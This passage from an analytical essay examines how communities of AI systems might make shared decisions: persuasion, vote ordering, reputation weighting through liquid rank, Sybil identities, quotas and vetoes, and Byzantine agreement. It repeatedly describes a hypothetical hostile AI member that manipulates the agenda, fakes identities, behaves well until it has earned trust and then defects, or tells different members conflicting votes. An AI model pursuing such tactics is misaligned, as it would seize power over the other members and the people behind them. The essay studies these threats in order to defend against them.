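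Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But an effect that lasts only until the ballot closes can still change the result. A decision to expel a member or sell a data centre may stand even after the voters have returned to their original opinion.

These results may not apply to every community. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and D's people might trust a colleague more than A. It is also uncertain who would benefit. A's faction would grow stronger if only A's owners had such a system. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if everyone had one, the companies that supply the systems and decide which positions they will argue for could gain power.

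### Choosing the order of the votes

A system can sometimes choose the result without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the example community has to choose among three suppliers, X, Y and Z. A and E have a financial interest and may not vote, but A arranges the ballots. The other members rank the suppliers as follows:

- B, with 25 votes, prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- C, with 15 votes, prefers Y to Z and Z to X.
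- D, with 12 votes, prefers Z to X and X to Y.

Any two of these members together hold a majority of the 52 votes. X therefore beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, so every supplier loses to one of the others. A schedules a vote between two suppliers, then another between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Result | Final vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X wins 37 to 15 | X against Z | Z, by 27 to 25 |
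| Y against Z | Y wins 40 to 12 | Y against X | X, by 37 to 15 |
| Z against X | Z wins 27 to 25 | Z against Y | Y, by 40 to 12 |

System A can make any supplier win by saving it for the final vote. Every vote is honest and every count is correct, so an audit of the ballots would find nothing wrong.

The voters could try to outwit A by voting tactically. In the second order, C knows that Y would later lose to X, the supplier C likes least. C can vote for Z in the first round instead, and Z then wins both votes by 27 to 25. But if A expects all three members to look ahead like this, it can choose another order. Each of the three orders still produces a different winner, so A only has to know how the others rank the suppliers and whether they will vote tactically.

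This trick works only when there is a cycle, because a supplier that would beat both others wins in any order. How often a community of AI systems would face a cycle is an open question, but whoever controls the agenda also has simpler options, such as leaving a supplier off the list. The community could let every member add options and ask for complete rankings on a single ballot. If a cycle appears, it could draw lots, which would still produce an arbitrary winner but would stop A from choosing it.

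### Rules for deliberation

Collecting private votes before discussion is one of the better-tested protections for tasks with a known answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, counting the first votes would have been nearly as accurate as counting the votes after debate, with fewer unanimous mistakes, but discussion helped a lot on logic puzzles. A community could record the first votes, let members debate, and delay any decision on which many changed sides. This has not been tested on contested decisions, and a first vote may be uninformed.

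The community would have to hide the others' votes from each voter until everyone has voted. A secret ballot alone would not be enough. It protects voters from pressure by others who might punish them, but Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's invented participants couldn't punish anyone. The models changed their answers because they had seen the participants' choices. Lee and colleagues suggest that prediction market platforms could similarly delay showing the group's overall position, but they have not tested this.

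There is little evidence for using a random speaking order. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* found that groups that kept the same order were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. None of the debaters was trying to mislead the rest, so the result doesn't show whether A would gain from always speaking first.

Limiting AI to short, slow messages made it only about as persuasive to people as the coached debaters, removing its lead over them. AI voters can read long messages quickly, so the same limit may not protect them. The number of apparent supporters may matter more for them, and five supporters were nearly as effective as ten. A limit per account would then fail if A could open four more accounts. The limit could also hurt E, an honest member who may need more than fifty words to explain what is wrong with a complicated proposal.

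Using diverse models has had mixed results. Soffer and colleagues found that models followed a wrong majority in 6.9 percent of trials when it was labelled as coming from another model family, about half the rate for unlabelled peers. But a correct warning from a model of another family could backfire. A community could hide from voters which model each member runs on, but share this information with an auditor, who needs it to look for copies. Soffer and colleagues did not test that arrangement, and members might still recognise one another's style.

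Different models offer less protection if they all read the same report. Suppose that B, C and D each judge proposals correctly 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 2.7 percent of cases, and the majority is right in 78.4 percent. If all three repeat what A tells them, and A is also right 70 percent of the time, they are all wrong in 30 percent of cases. The community could therefore require members to consult separate sources before they see A's summary. These figures are only illustrative, though, and real sources often copy from one another, so members' errors may still overlap.

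Soffer and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, having models reason step by step before answering, which reduced conformity with a wrong, unlabelled majority from 13.3 to 6.7 percent. Reasoning helps when there is an error to find, but a contested proposal may not contain one. A selective account of the proposal's benefits and drawbacks could still sway a careful voter.

Abedini and colleagues propose making members more stubborn or having them reduce their trust in a member that appears to be misleading the group. More stubborn members find it harder to agree. Adjusting trust avoids much of that problem, and they report that it worked even against attackers that adapted to it. On a question with a right answer, a member that keeps insisting on a wrong one deserves to lose trust. In a dispute over money, however, E may be stubborn because the proposal would ruin its owner. A rule that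 reduces trust in stubborn members could therefore weaken a hostile system, but it could also help a faction silence its opponents.

Someone also has to enforce these rules. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish multi-agent systems run by one organisation, those that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. In the first two, the organisations could impose a message limit or a random agenda. On the open internet, B, C, D and E could agree to ignore long messages from A, but they couldn't stop A from sending the same arguments to the people who instruct them.

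## Voting weight earned by reputation

Persuasion changes how members vote. Under Proof-of-Reputation, the remedy that Kolonin and colleagues propose, members' opinions of one another also determine how many votes each member gets.

The weights in the example community could come from such a rule. Suppose A to E have reputations of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.24 and 0.16, which add up to 2. If votes are divided in proportion to reputation, they get 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 percent. A can't become dominant just by improving its own reputation, because the maximum is 1 and even that would give it only about 45 percent of the votes. To get more than half, it also needs the others' reputations to fall from a total of 1.2 to less than 1.

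### How liquid rank computes a reputation

Kolonin and colleagues' algorithm, liquid rank, gives more weight to ratings from reputable members. It builds on PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more than one from an obscure page.

Members rate each other from −1 to +1, for example after a purchase. A payment or a comment can also serve as an implicit rating. At regular intervals, often once a day, the system averages the ratings that each member has received. In the simplified formula that Kolonin and colleagues published in 2018, the result for member $i$ in period $t$ is

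$$\Delta_i(t)=\frac{\sum_{j,e}F_{ije}\,G_{ije}\,R_j(t-1)}{\sum_{j,e}G_{ije}\,R_j(t-1)}$$

Here $F_{ije}$ is the rating that member $j$ gave $i$ for transaction $e$, $G_{ije}$ is the value of that transaction, and $R_j(t-1)$ is $j$'s reputation at the end of the previous period. Suppose a member receives a rating of −1 from a rater with a reputation of 0.9, and ratings of +1 from two raters with 0.5 each. If all three transactions had the same value, the result is

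$$\frac{-0.9+0.5+0.5}{0.9+0.5+0.5}=\frac{0.1}{1.9}\approx 0.05$$

A simple average of the three ratings would be 0.33. The one respected critic almost cancels out the two admirers.

The next step is normalisation. The system divides every member's result by the largest result in the community, ignoring minus signs, so that the most extreme result becomes 1 or −1. It then blends this normalised result, $P_i(t)$, with the member's past reputation:

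$$R_i(t)=\gamma\,R_i(t-1)+(1-\gamma)\,P_i(t)$$

The number $\gamma$, which Kolonin and colleagues call conservatism, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the past counts. A member that receives no ratings gets a fixed value in place of $P_i(t)$. In their simulations this value was usually 0, so an inactive member's reputation decayed. Newcomers start with a default reputation, often 0.5.

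Suppose the member in the example had a reputation of 0.6, and another member got a perfect result, so normalisation changes nothing. With $\gamma=0.5$, the first member's new reputation is 0.33. If nobody had rated it, its reputation would have fallen to 0.30, so the two good ratings and one bad one made a difference of only 0.03.

Averaging also means that the raters' reputations matter only when the raters disagree. A member whose only rating is +1 from an account with a reputation of 0.01 scores 1, the same as a member with a thousand +1 ratings from the most respected members. *A Reputation System for Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019) adds up the weighted ratings instead. A single friendly rating then has little effect, but a busy member gains more reputation than an equally good one with fewer customers.

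Either way, reputable members can reduce the weight of their rivals' votes. Suppose that, for transactions of equal value, A rates B −1 while C, D and E each rate it +1. A's reputation of 0.8 outweighs their combined 0.7, so B's average rating is −0.07. With $\gamma=0.5$, and again no change from normalisation, B's reputation drops from 0.5 to 0.22. If A's reputation later reaches 1 and everyone else's reputation stays the same, A has 52 percent of the votes.

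### The four principles

The 2022 paper by Kolonin and colleagues sets out four principles for earning reputation:

1. All members may rate one another, explicitly or implicitly, and the raters' own reputations count.
2. Recent ratings have more effect than old ones.
3. All reputations and ratings are public, so that anyone can check them for cheating.
4. Ratings by humans have unconditional precedence over ratings by AI systems.

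The third principle makes the system easier to audit, but it may discourage honest criticism. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites research showing that fear of retaliation biases public feedback, and that eBay's ratings were overwhelmingly positive and often mutual. The fear is worse when ratings determine voting weight, because retaliation can do more damage than the original criticism. If B, C and D rate everyone +1 and E rates A −1, A's average falls from 1 to 0.73, but if A then rates E −1, E's average falls from 1 to 0.13.

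The formula doesn't include the fourth principle, since it treats human and AI raters the same. Kolonin and colleagues also don't explain what unconditional precedence means. AI ratings might count only when no human has rated the member, or they might just have less weight. Under the first reading, one person's rating would cancel those of any number of AI systems.

### Money in the formula

Kolonin and colleagues offer reputation as an alternative to rule by money, yet their formula gives a rating for a purchase worth 1,000 a hundred times the weight of a rating for a purchase worth 10. They weight ratings this way to protect honest members from fake ratings. In the simulations for *A Reputation System for Marketplaces*, a fifth of the members were dishonest. Each made ten times as many transactions as an honest member, all of them cheap, to praise fake sellers. Ratings without money weights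 gave no protection in any of the conditions tested. With the weights, and with honest purchases 100 times as expensive as fake ones, honest members' losses fell from 1.1 percent of their spending to 0.1 percent.

In *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of AI agents, agents can't buy, trade or transfer reputation, and economic success can't directly raise it. Reputation scores come from monitoring and from rulings on disputes, and they affect how well an agent does in business. These rules stop a rich member from buying reputation to gain votes, but they make the community depend on whoever does the monitoring.

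### Fraud in a simulated marketplace

The best-known weakness of online ratings is that cheats can open new accounts when their old ones get a bad reputation. Kolonin and colleagues (2022) simulated marketplaces with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 members that traded for three, six and twelve months respectively. Nine in ten members were buyers and the rest sellers. Five percent of the sellers charged for fake services, and 5 percent of the buyers gave those sellers false praise. Honest buyers who bought from a cheat always rated it badly and never bought from it again. At the end of each campaign, all the cheats changed their identities.

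The table shows how much of honest buyers' spending went to dishonest sellers in the six-month market with 1,000 members. The results for the other markets were nearly the same. The last two columns add a weight for how long the rater had been in the market or how much it had spent there.

| Length of campaign | No reputation system | PageRank-like | Weighted by transaction value | Also by rater's time | Also by rater's spending |
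|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4.4% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 30 days | 3.9% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 92 days | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 182 days | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 2.2% |

The PageRank-like version increased losses by 7 to 19 percent compared with having no reputation system, presumably because buyers trusted the false praise. Weighting by transaction value always helped, but in the longest campaigns it cut losses by only 2 percent. Weighting by the rater's time on the market worked best, cutting losses by 96 percent in ten-day campaigns and 41 percent in 182-day campaigns.

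These are good results against cheats who come and go, but they have limited bearing on a shared decision process, because buyers and sellers were separate groups and nobody rated the buyers. The buyers' standing as raters came from their time or spending. In a voting community, it would have to come from ratings by other members, whose standing would also come from ratings. The simulation left out this circularity, which is what makes liquid rank "liquid".

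Kolonin and colleagues also warned in *A Reputation System for Marketplaces* that in a market with extremely high fraud, it may be safer not to use a reputation system. If there is about as much fraudulent trade as honest trade, cheats can control the scores, and people who trust the scores may be worse off than those who rely on their own experience.

### How reputation collects at the top

Proof-of-Reputation is supposed to prevent the concentration of power that money produces. But when Kolonin and colleagues tried their formula on real networks in 2018, a few members got very high reputations and everyone else got zero. They called the result for the Ethereum blockchain, where payments served as ratings, "winner takes all". They therefore replaced payments and scores with their logarithms, which produced a more plausible, though still very uneven, distribution.

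Taking logarithms of payments helps small members, but it also helps cheats. If a payment of $v$ has a weight of $\log_{10}(1+v)$, a real purchase worth 1,000 has a weight of 3 and a fake one worth 10 has a weight of 1.04. The real purchase then counts about three times as much as the fake one instead of a hundred times as much, so a cheat that makes ten fake purchases for every real one easily outweighs the real purchases. Both marketplace studies from 2019 found that taking logarithms of payments made the reputation system worse. A community therefore can't just choose the setting that spreads votes most evenly, because that setting may also make votes easier to fake.

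How members use the scores also matters. *A Reputation System for Market Security and Equity* (Kolonin, Duong and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated market in which 90 percent of members both bought and sold, so raters received ratings too. In one version, members chose the suppliers with the highest scores, and in the other, each supplier's chance of being chosen was proportional to its score. When members chose only the highest scorers, many good suppliers never got a chance to show what they could do. There was more inequality that quality didn't justify (0.43 against 0.26, on a scale where 0 is perfectly fair) and less satisfaction (0.76 against 0.89).

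The finding on satisfaction may depend on the market, since choosing the best increased satisfaction in one of the 2019 simulations. Still, the feedback could also arise among voters. If everyone hires A because it has the best score, A collects most of the new ratings, and B has little chance to prove itself.

Which activities earn reputation also matters. *Proof of Useful Attestation* (2026), a proposal for a blockchain on which members called validators vouch for claims, considers letting reputation count in votes on the blockchain's rules. This might prevent capture by the rich, but it could also entrench the validators at the expense of ordinary users, because only the validators' work earns reputation. Kolonin and colleagues' formula can compute a separate reputation for each field, such as painting, stock prediction or pizza delivery. This helps people find a good painter, but a high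 reputation in any of the listed fields doesn't obviously qualify someone to decide whom to expel.

Liquid democracy offers evidence from real votes. Members can vote themselves or pass their vote to a delegate, who can pass it on again. Liquid rank is similar, but members hand over power by rating others and may not think of this as delegating. Germany's Pirate Party used liquid democracy for internal decisions on an online platform. Christoph Kling and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, found that some members became "super-voters", with so many delegated votes that they had great power in theory, but that in practice they mostly voted with the majority.

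Robin Fritsch, Marino Müller and Roger Wattenhofer (2022), in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, studied three blockchain organisations that let token holders delegate their votes. They similarly found that a small number of accounts held most of the voting power but rarely overturned what the smaller voters wanted.

Both studies show that delegated votes can concentrate in a few hands without anyone planning it. They are more reassuring about how human delegates use those votes, since delegates who abuse them may lose them. But an AI system that planned to use its power only once would also vote with the majority until then.

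### Members that rate each other up

A ring of members could inflate one another's reputations. *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019) describes simulations in which dishonest members formed rings of about eight and gave each other good ratings. In a market with relatively little fraudulent trade, the best settings for the reputation system cut honest members' losses from 0.06 to 0.03 percent of their spending. In a market with much more fraud, every setting in the same experiment increased losses, from 0.06 percent without a reputation system to between 0.07 and 1.32 percent. In another experiment on the market with more fraud, purchases surged every week. Updating the scores weekly reduced losses to 0.05 percent, compared with 0.07 percent without a reputation system, while daily updates raised them to 0.36 percent.

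An option in the algorithm averages all the ratings one member gives another within a period, so a member can't boost another's reputation by praising it a thousand times a day. This doesn't stop a ring of many members who each praise the others once.

A ring may also form without any dishonesty. Suppose A, C and E are copies of one model and sincerely prefer the kind of work they all do. Their reputations add up to 1.26, against 0.74 for B and D. If the three rate B −1 and D rates it +1, B's weighted average is −0.68, however good its work is. Members that together hold most of the reputation can therefore decide who earns more of it. Kolonin and colleagues criticise Proof-of-Stake for the same kind of feedback loop.

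Fake members, called Sybil identities, can make a group look much larger than it is. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation system can be sybilproof, meaning that none can guarantee that members gain nothing from Sybil identities. Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains that a system is symmetric if relabelling the members leaves their reputations unchanged. Reputations in such a system depend only on who rated whom and how, not on the members' names.

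Under a symmetric reputation system, even E, the smallest member of the example community, can gain a majority of the votes. E invents a false A, B, C and D, and has them exchange ratings with one another and with E exactly as the real ones do. Nothing in the ratings then distinguishes the false A from the real A, so the system must give both the same reputation, and likewise for the others. The four false members therefore have as many votes as the four real ones, and E's own vote gives it a majority.

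In its basic form, liquid rank is symmetric. It uses ratings, payments and past scores, and every newcomer starts with the same default. E would have to imitate the payments too, but the money would only move between its own accounts, so it might pay only fees. Weighting by time on the market would slow the imitation, since E would have to maintain the false members for as long as the real ones have existed. Human precedence would stop it if the real ratings came from people and the false members couldn't pass as people.

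Cheng and Friedman also proved that some asymmetric systems are sybilproof. These systems treat certain members differently, for instance by measuring everyone's reputation from the point of view of a trusted member. If B is trusted, the false members E invents can gain reputation only through ratings that lead from B to them, which they can't create themselves. Later researchers found such systems less safe than they had seemed. *MeritRank* (2022) finds vulnerabilities in three kinds of reputation system that earlier work had considered resistant to false identities. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), Stannat, Ileri and colleagues propose stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's.

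An asymmetric system also requires a choice of which members to trust. If each member calculates reputations from its own point of view, B and D may get different totals for A, and they have to agree on one before they can count a vote. If everyone uses the same trusted members, a faction knows which members to target.

### Scores from outside the community

Outside information could break the symmetry. In *Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation*, published in July 2026, Nejc Znidar and Kolonin combine a member's reputation within the community with scores from other sources, such as an identity check or its standing on another platform:

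$$R_i(t)=h_1\,R_i^{\text{core}}(t)+\sum_{k=2}^{n}h_k\,R_i^{k}(t),\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n}h_k=1$$

The core reputation $R_i^{\text{core}}$ comes from ratings in the community, $R_i^k$ is the score from outside source $k$, and each $h$ is the weight of one source. The combined reputation determines how much the member's ratings of others count. In one of Znidar and Kolonin's examples, a member receives a steady stream of modest ratings and one burst of better ones. The burst raises the member's reputation, but the effect disappears after about 15 periods.

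But the outside scores may protect a member too much after it has lost the community's trust. In the same paper's example, the community's ratings have a weight of 0.8 and the outside source has a weight of 0.2. If A has a perfect outside score and its core reputation falls to 0, its overall score is still 0.2, which is higher than E's 0.16. A faction that controls the outside source could give this minimum to all its members. Znidar and Kolonin say they still need simulations to assess how well the system resists strategic manipulation.

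Prost also uses several signals, but takes the lowest as the member's score. Suppose A's customers rate it 0.9 and independent reviewers rate it 0.3. An average with equal weights gives A 0.6, which A can raise by buying more praise from customers. Under Prost's rule, A scores 0.3, and more praise from customers would not raise it. In simulations with invented data, networks of fake identities and rings of colluding members lost rank under this rule once they cheated more than a little, but honest members' ranks also reflected the quality of their work less closely. Prost designed the system for scientific publishing and has not built it, so how it would work among voters is uncertain.

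### A system that earns trust and then defects

None of these protections stops a system that earns its reputation through good work and then attacks. In the hostile-AI scenario, A could do excellent work for years, receive honest praise and gain votes as a result. Ratings are based on past behavior, and a capable system with bad goals has a strong reason to behave well while others are watching.

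A might not even have to do difficult work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Weighting by transaction value makes this less rewarding, because simple tasks usually pay less. But the weighting doesn't help if A is also good at tasks that pay well.

In the marketplace simulation, weighting by time worked less well the longer the cheats kept their accounts. The cheats never did any honest business, so the simulation doesn't include a system like A, which behaves well for a long time before it defects. Such a system would benefit from a rule that rewards long membership. Ten years of good behaviour is a considerable sacrifice for a person, but it may not be for an AI system, and its owners would earn money in the meantime.

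Once A attacks, the others can punish it only by rating it badly. Suppose A has a reputation of 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 0.8. If everyone rates it −1 from then on, its reputation falls to 0.52 after one period, 0.22 after two and just below zero after three. With daily updates, A would keep some of its votes for two days after everyone had turned against it. That would be enough time to change the rules, which took the new committee on Steem nine minutes. With $\gamma=0.5$, A would lose all its votes at the first update, but one day of unfair ratings could then do the same to an honest member.

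Kolonin and colleagues noticed a related problem in their simulated markets. When honest buyers used the scores to avoid cheats, fewer of them had bad experiences to report, and the scores became less accurate. They concluded that some honest members have to be harmed so that their ratings can protect the rest. This may be acceptable when the harm is a bad purchase. But a hostile system with a majority of the voting weight could do its damage in one decision, such as abolishing the ratings, and the warning would then come too late to help anyone.

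Proof-of-Reputation can still make defection less attractive. A system that cheats loses both its customers and its influence, and the years it spends earning trust give others time to discover its plans. This works as long as the system values its future in the community more than the gain from a single vote. The community could keep that gain small by not letting reputation alone decide the most important questions.

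### A faction that uses human precedence

Of the four principles, only human precedence was clearly meant for the hostile-AI scenario. If all the AI members praise A while it harms people, those people can rate A down and their ratings prevail. But the rule depends on people noticing the harm in time, and Kolonin and colleagues themselves argue that AI communities will be too fast for human control. A may also get high ratings from people who depend on it for information.

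In the faction scenario, the same rule helps two of A's owners, whom A serves at everyone else's expense. Suppose B, C, D and E have discovered this and rate A −1, while the two owners, who have reputations of 0.5 each, rate it +1. If all ratings count by reputation and the transactions have equal value, A's average is −0.09. If human ratings override AI ratings and no other person has rated A, the four AI members' correct ratings are ignored and A's average is 1.

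To do this, the faction only needs to outnumber the people who rate A, and there may be few of them. Most people behind the other systems may never rate A, because they bought an AI system to avoid such chores.

A faction could also acquire a reputation that someone else earned. If A has served its customers well for five years and a new owner buys the company that runs it, A keeps its score even if the new owner changes its instructions. Conversely, *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out that a trustworthy agent could lose reputation unfairly by carrying out malicious human instructions. The people who gave those instructions could then hire another agent with a clean record. To prevent this, the community would have to rate the people who give instructions as well as the systems that follow them.

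If only bad human ratings took precedence, the two owners could no longer save A, but they could destroy B's reputation by rating it −1. A better rule might give human ratings precedence only when people from different groups agree. The two owners would then need support from outside their faction to save A or ruin B. Prost describes a working example, Community Notes on the social network X, which selects comments that users with different views have found helpful. But the rule would also make it harder to act against a hostile A, because its customers might keep praising it long after everyone else had seen the danger.

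## Thresholds, vetoes and agreement despite faulty members

Proof-of-Reputation determines how many votes each member has. The community must also choose a quota, the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. Raising the quota seems like a simple way to restrain A without taking votes away from it.

With a quota of 51, A can pass a proposal together with B, C or D. With a quota of 67, A needs at least two partners, because even with B's support it has only 65 votes. But B, C, D and E together have only 60 votes, so nothing can pass without A. The higher quota therefore gives A a veto, the power to block a decision alone. The table shows how often each member's vote is decisive under four quotas, counted as in the Banzhaf index.

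| Quota | A | B | C | D | E | Members that can pass a proposal with A alone | Members with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | B, C, D | none |
| 60 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | B | none |
| 67 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | none | A |
| 76 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | none | A, B |

Raising the quota from 51 to 67 cuts A's share of the deciding votes from 12 of 24 (50 percent) to 9 of 21 (43 percent). But it also makes A safer if A mainly wants to be left alone, because B, C and D can no longer expel it, and neither can anyone else. A hostile A, or a faction behind it, can therefore keep whatever it gained before the change.

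The harm a veto does depends on what happens when no proposal passes. If the community carries on as before, A can only block changes. But if the shared budget lapses every month unless members renew it, A can demand something in return for its votes each time.

A quota of 60 avoids the veto and still stops A from ruling with C or D alone. However, the other four must all vote together to overrule A, and A can prevent this by winning over E alone. The community could also leave A out of any vote on its own expulsion and require more than half of the remaining 60 votes. That works well against a hostile A, but B and E have 33 of those votes, so they could also expel A if it were an honest rival.

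### Caps, double majorities, rotation and lot

A cap limits the votes of any one member. With a cap of 25, A and B have 25 votes each and the total falls to 85. A can still pass proposals with B, but no longer with C or D alone. *How Hard is Asynchronous Weight Reassignment?* (2023) gives a condition for choosing a cap. A system that decides by weighted majority can survive the loss of any $f$ members if the $f$ largest weights add up to less than half of the total. Without a cap, the example community can lose A, which has 40 of 100 votes, but not both A and B, which have 65. With a cap of 17, A and B would have 34 of 69 votes, and the other three could carry on without them.

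A cap causes no delay, but it makes a member's votes depend less on the record that earned them. A can also evade the cap by opening a second account, and an owner of two members gets two full allowances.

A double majority requires a proposal to win both a vote among the AI systems and a vote among the people. This would have stopped the 28 people behind A and D who outvoted the other 72, because their proposal would have lost the people's vote. It would also stop a hostile A that had captured D's votes. But either side can block the other, so A and D could use their 52 votes to reject a shutdown that every person wanted. People also need days for decisions that AI systems make in seconds. A community could reserve the double majority for expulsions and changes to the rules, where a few days' delay is usually bearable.

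Rotation gives each member a turn at a powerful job, such as setting the agenda. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes systems of language models with a fixed leader and others in which the leader changes. Rotation limits how long a bad leader stays, but A may need only one turn to do something irreversible. Bad leaders can also follow one another. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* that several malicious leaders in a row force one such system into resource-intensive re-elections. If A and D are both malicious and the five members take turns in a repeating random order, one leads directly after the other in half of all possible orders.

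Selection by lot makes it hard to prepare an attack, because nobody knows in advance who will decide. If the community drew a panel of 15 from the 100 people, the faction of 28 would have a majority on about 2 percent of panels. But if the faction could resubmit its proposal to a new panel each time, it would have an even chance of success within 30 attempts. Small panels are riskier. If the community drew three of its five AI systems and gave each one vote, any two malicious members would have a majority on three panels in ten. This is true even of D and E, which have only 20 votes in an ordinary ballot.

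### Why three members cannot cope with one traitor

All these rules assume that members agree on how everyone voted. A dishonest member can attack that assumption by telling some members one thing and others another. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out how many such members a group can tolerate. They imagine generals around an enemy city who communicate by messenger and must all attack or all retreat, although some of them are traitors. When one general gives an order, all loyal generals must act alike, and if the one giving the order is loyal, they must obey it. With unsigned messages, a group of $n$ generals can guarantee this despite $f$ traitors only if

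$$n\ge 3f+1$$

Suppose A, B and C must all approve or all reject a payment, and A announces which. B hears "approve" from A, but C tells B that A said "reject". Either C is lying or A has told them different things, and B must act the same way in both cases because it can't tell which is true. If C is the liar, A is honest, and B has to follow A and approve. B must therefore also approve if A is the liar. But in that case C is honest and did hear "reject" from A, so the same reasoning obliges C to reject, and the two honest members do opposite things.

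A fourth member solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what they heard from A, and each follows the majority of three reports, its own from A and the two from the others. If C lies about an order to approve, B still has two reports of "approve" against one. If A lies, telling B and C to approve and D to reject, all three end up with the same reports and approve.

The same limit applies to larger groups. If six members could cope with two traitors, three members could each act as two of the six and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Five equal members can therefore tolerate only one fault, and tolerating two takes seven. Tolerating more traitors also takes more messages. With Lamport and colleagues' method, a single announcement takes 9 messages among four members with one possible traitor, 156 among seven with two, and 3,609 among ten with three. Later protocols need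 far fewer messages.

Signatures help, because C can't forge an order from A, and two conflicting orders signed by A would prove that A had lied. Lamport and colleagues show that with unforgeable signatures, loyal members can agree despite any number of traitors. But their proof assumes that members notice when a message is missing, and on the internet members can't tell a late message from one that nobody sent. *Swiper* (2023), a paper on protocols with weighted votes, notes that most practical protocols still need fewer than a third of the members to be faulty. This limit is the protocols' fault threshold, the largest share of members that can fail or act maliciously without preventing correct agreement.

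### What A can do with 40 votes

When votes have different weights, the limit applies to the faulty members' share of the total weight. A has 40 percent of the weight, so it can break the agreement by itself without a majority.

Suppose a decision is final once it has 67 votes. A tells B and E that it votes to hire supplier X, but tells C and D that it votes for supplier Y. B and E also vote for X, while C and D vote for Y. B and E therefore count 73 votes for X, C and D count 67 for Y, and each group considers its choice final. They can discover the fraud by comparing the votes A sent them, but they may already have paid both suppliers by then.

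Any two groups that each hold 67 of the 100 votes must share at least 34. If the faulty members held 33 or fewer, at least one honest member would be in both groups, and an honest member doesn't vote twice. But A has 40 votes, which is enough to fill the overlap alone.

Changing the quota alone doesn't solve both problems. At 60, the community can carry on if A falls silent, but B can cheat as well, because A and B (65 votes) and B, C, D and E (60 votes) both reach the quota and share only B. At 71, nobody can cheat alone, but A can halt everything. The cap of 25 solves both problems. With a total of 85 votes and a quota of 57, the community can do without any one member, and any two groups that reach the quota share at least 29 votes, more than any single member holds.

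### Agreement on a bad decision

Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they didn't try to define a bad plan. They reason that if the generals follow the majority, a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and then "neither decision could be called bad". This is reasonable for generals who all want to win and merely see different parts of the battlefield, but less convincing for a community whose members want different things. If the other four are split by 33 votes to 27 over giving A the shared data centre, the transfer could still be harmful despite the close vote. A may also have caused the split by persuading C and D.

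The protocol also does not stop the faction of 28, because A and D can follow it perfectly. It only ensures that B, C and E record the same result, so the faction's victory is undisputed.

### How well language models reach agreement

Language models that try to agree by talking lack the guarantee of agreement offered by the generals' method, which specifies exactly what each member must do. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of the starting numbers within 50 rounds. No agent benefited from one number over another. Even with no malicious agents, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs succeeded. Groups running on the larger of two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 percent of runs, and those on Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. Success fell from 46.6 percent in groups of four to 33.3 percent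 in groups of sixteen.

Groups using the larger model succeeded less often when the instructions warned that some members might be malicious, even though all the agents were honest. They succeeded in 59.1 percent of runs with the warning and 75.4 percent without it.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones. The success rate collapsed even with one, nearly always because the group ran out of time and rarely because it settled on an invalid number. The experimenters had told the malicious agents to prevent agreement, so the results don't show whether an agent could steer the group towards a number it favoured. The models were also small and came from one family. The results are still a good reason for a community to let its members discuss a proposal in words but leave the counting to an ordinary program.

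Lee, Yun and colleagues found that one malicious agent can steer a group on questions with a right answer. They tested seven agents: four on a strong model, two on a weaker one, and an adversary that always claimed to be completely certain. Under an existing method that gives more weight to agents that report more confidence, the group's average accuracy on 30 common-sense questions fell from 69.0 to 14.3 percent when all agents were connected. In the researchers' own method, each agent scores the others' answers itself and ignores up to three that it rates below its own. Accuracy under this method stayed at 69.5 percent. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell less under the older method, from 52.7 to 42.3 percent, and hardly changed under the new one.

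A community should not let members vouch for their own reliability. Having members judge one another's answers works less well when a proposal has no right answer, because they may then ignore whoever disagrees with them.

### Members that fail together

The $3f+1$ rule limits how many members may be faulty, whatever the cause. If each of five equal members has a 10 percent chance of being faulty and the faults are independent, the chance that three or more are faulty at once is 0.9 percent. If A, C and E run on the same model and share its faults, that chance rises to 10 percent. Unlike deliberate collusion, shared faults don't require anyone to plan them.

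Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a set of 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

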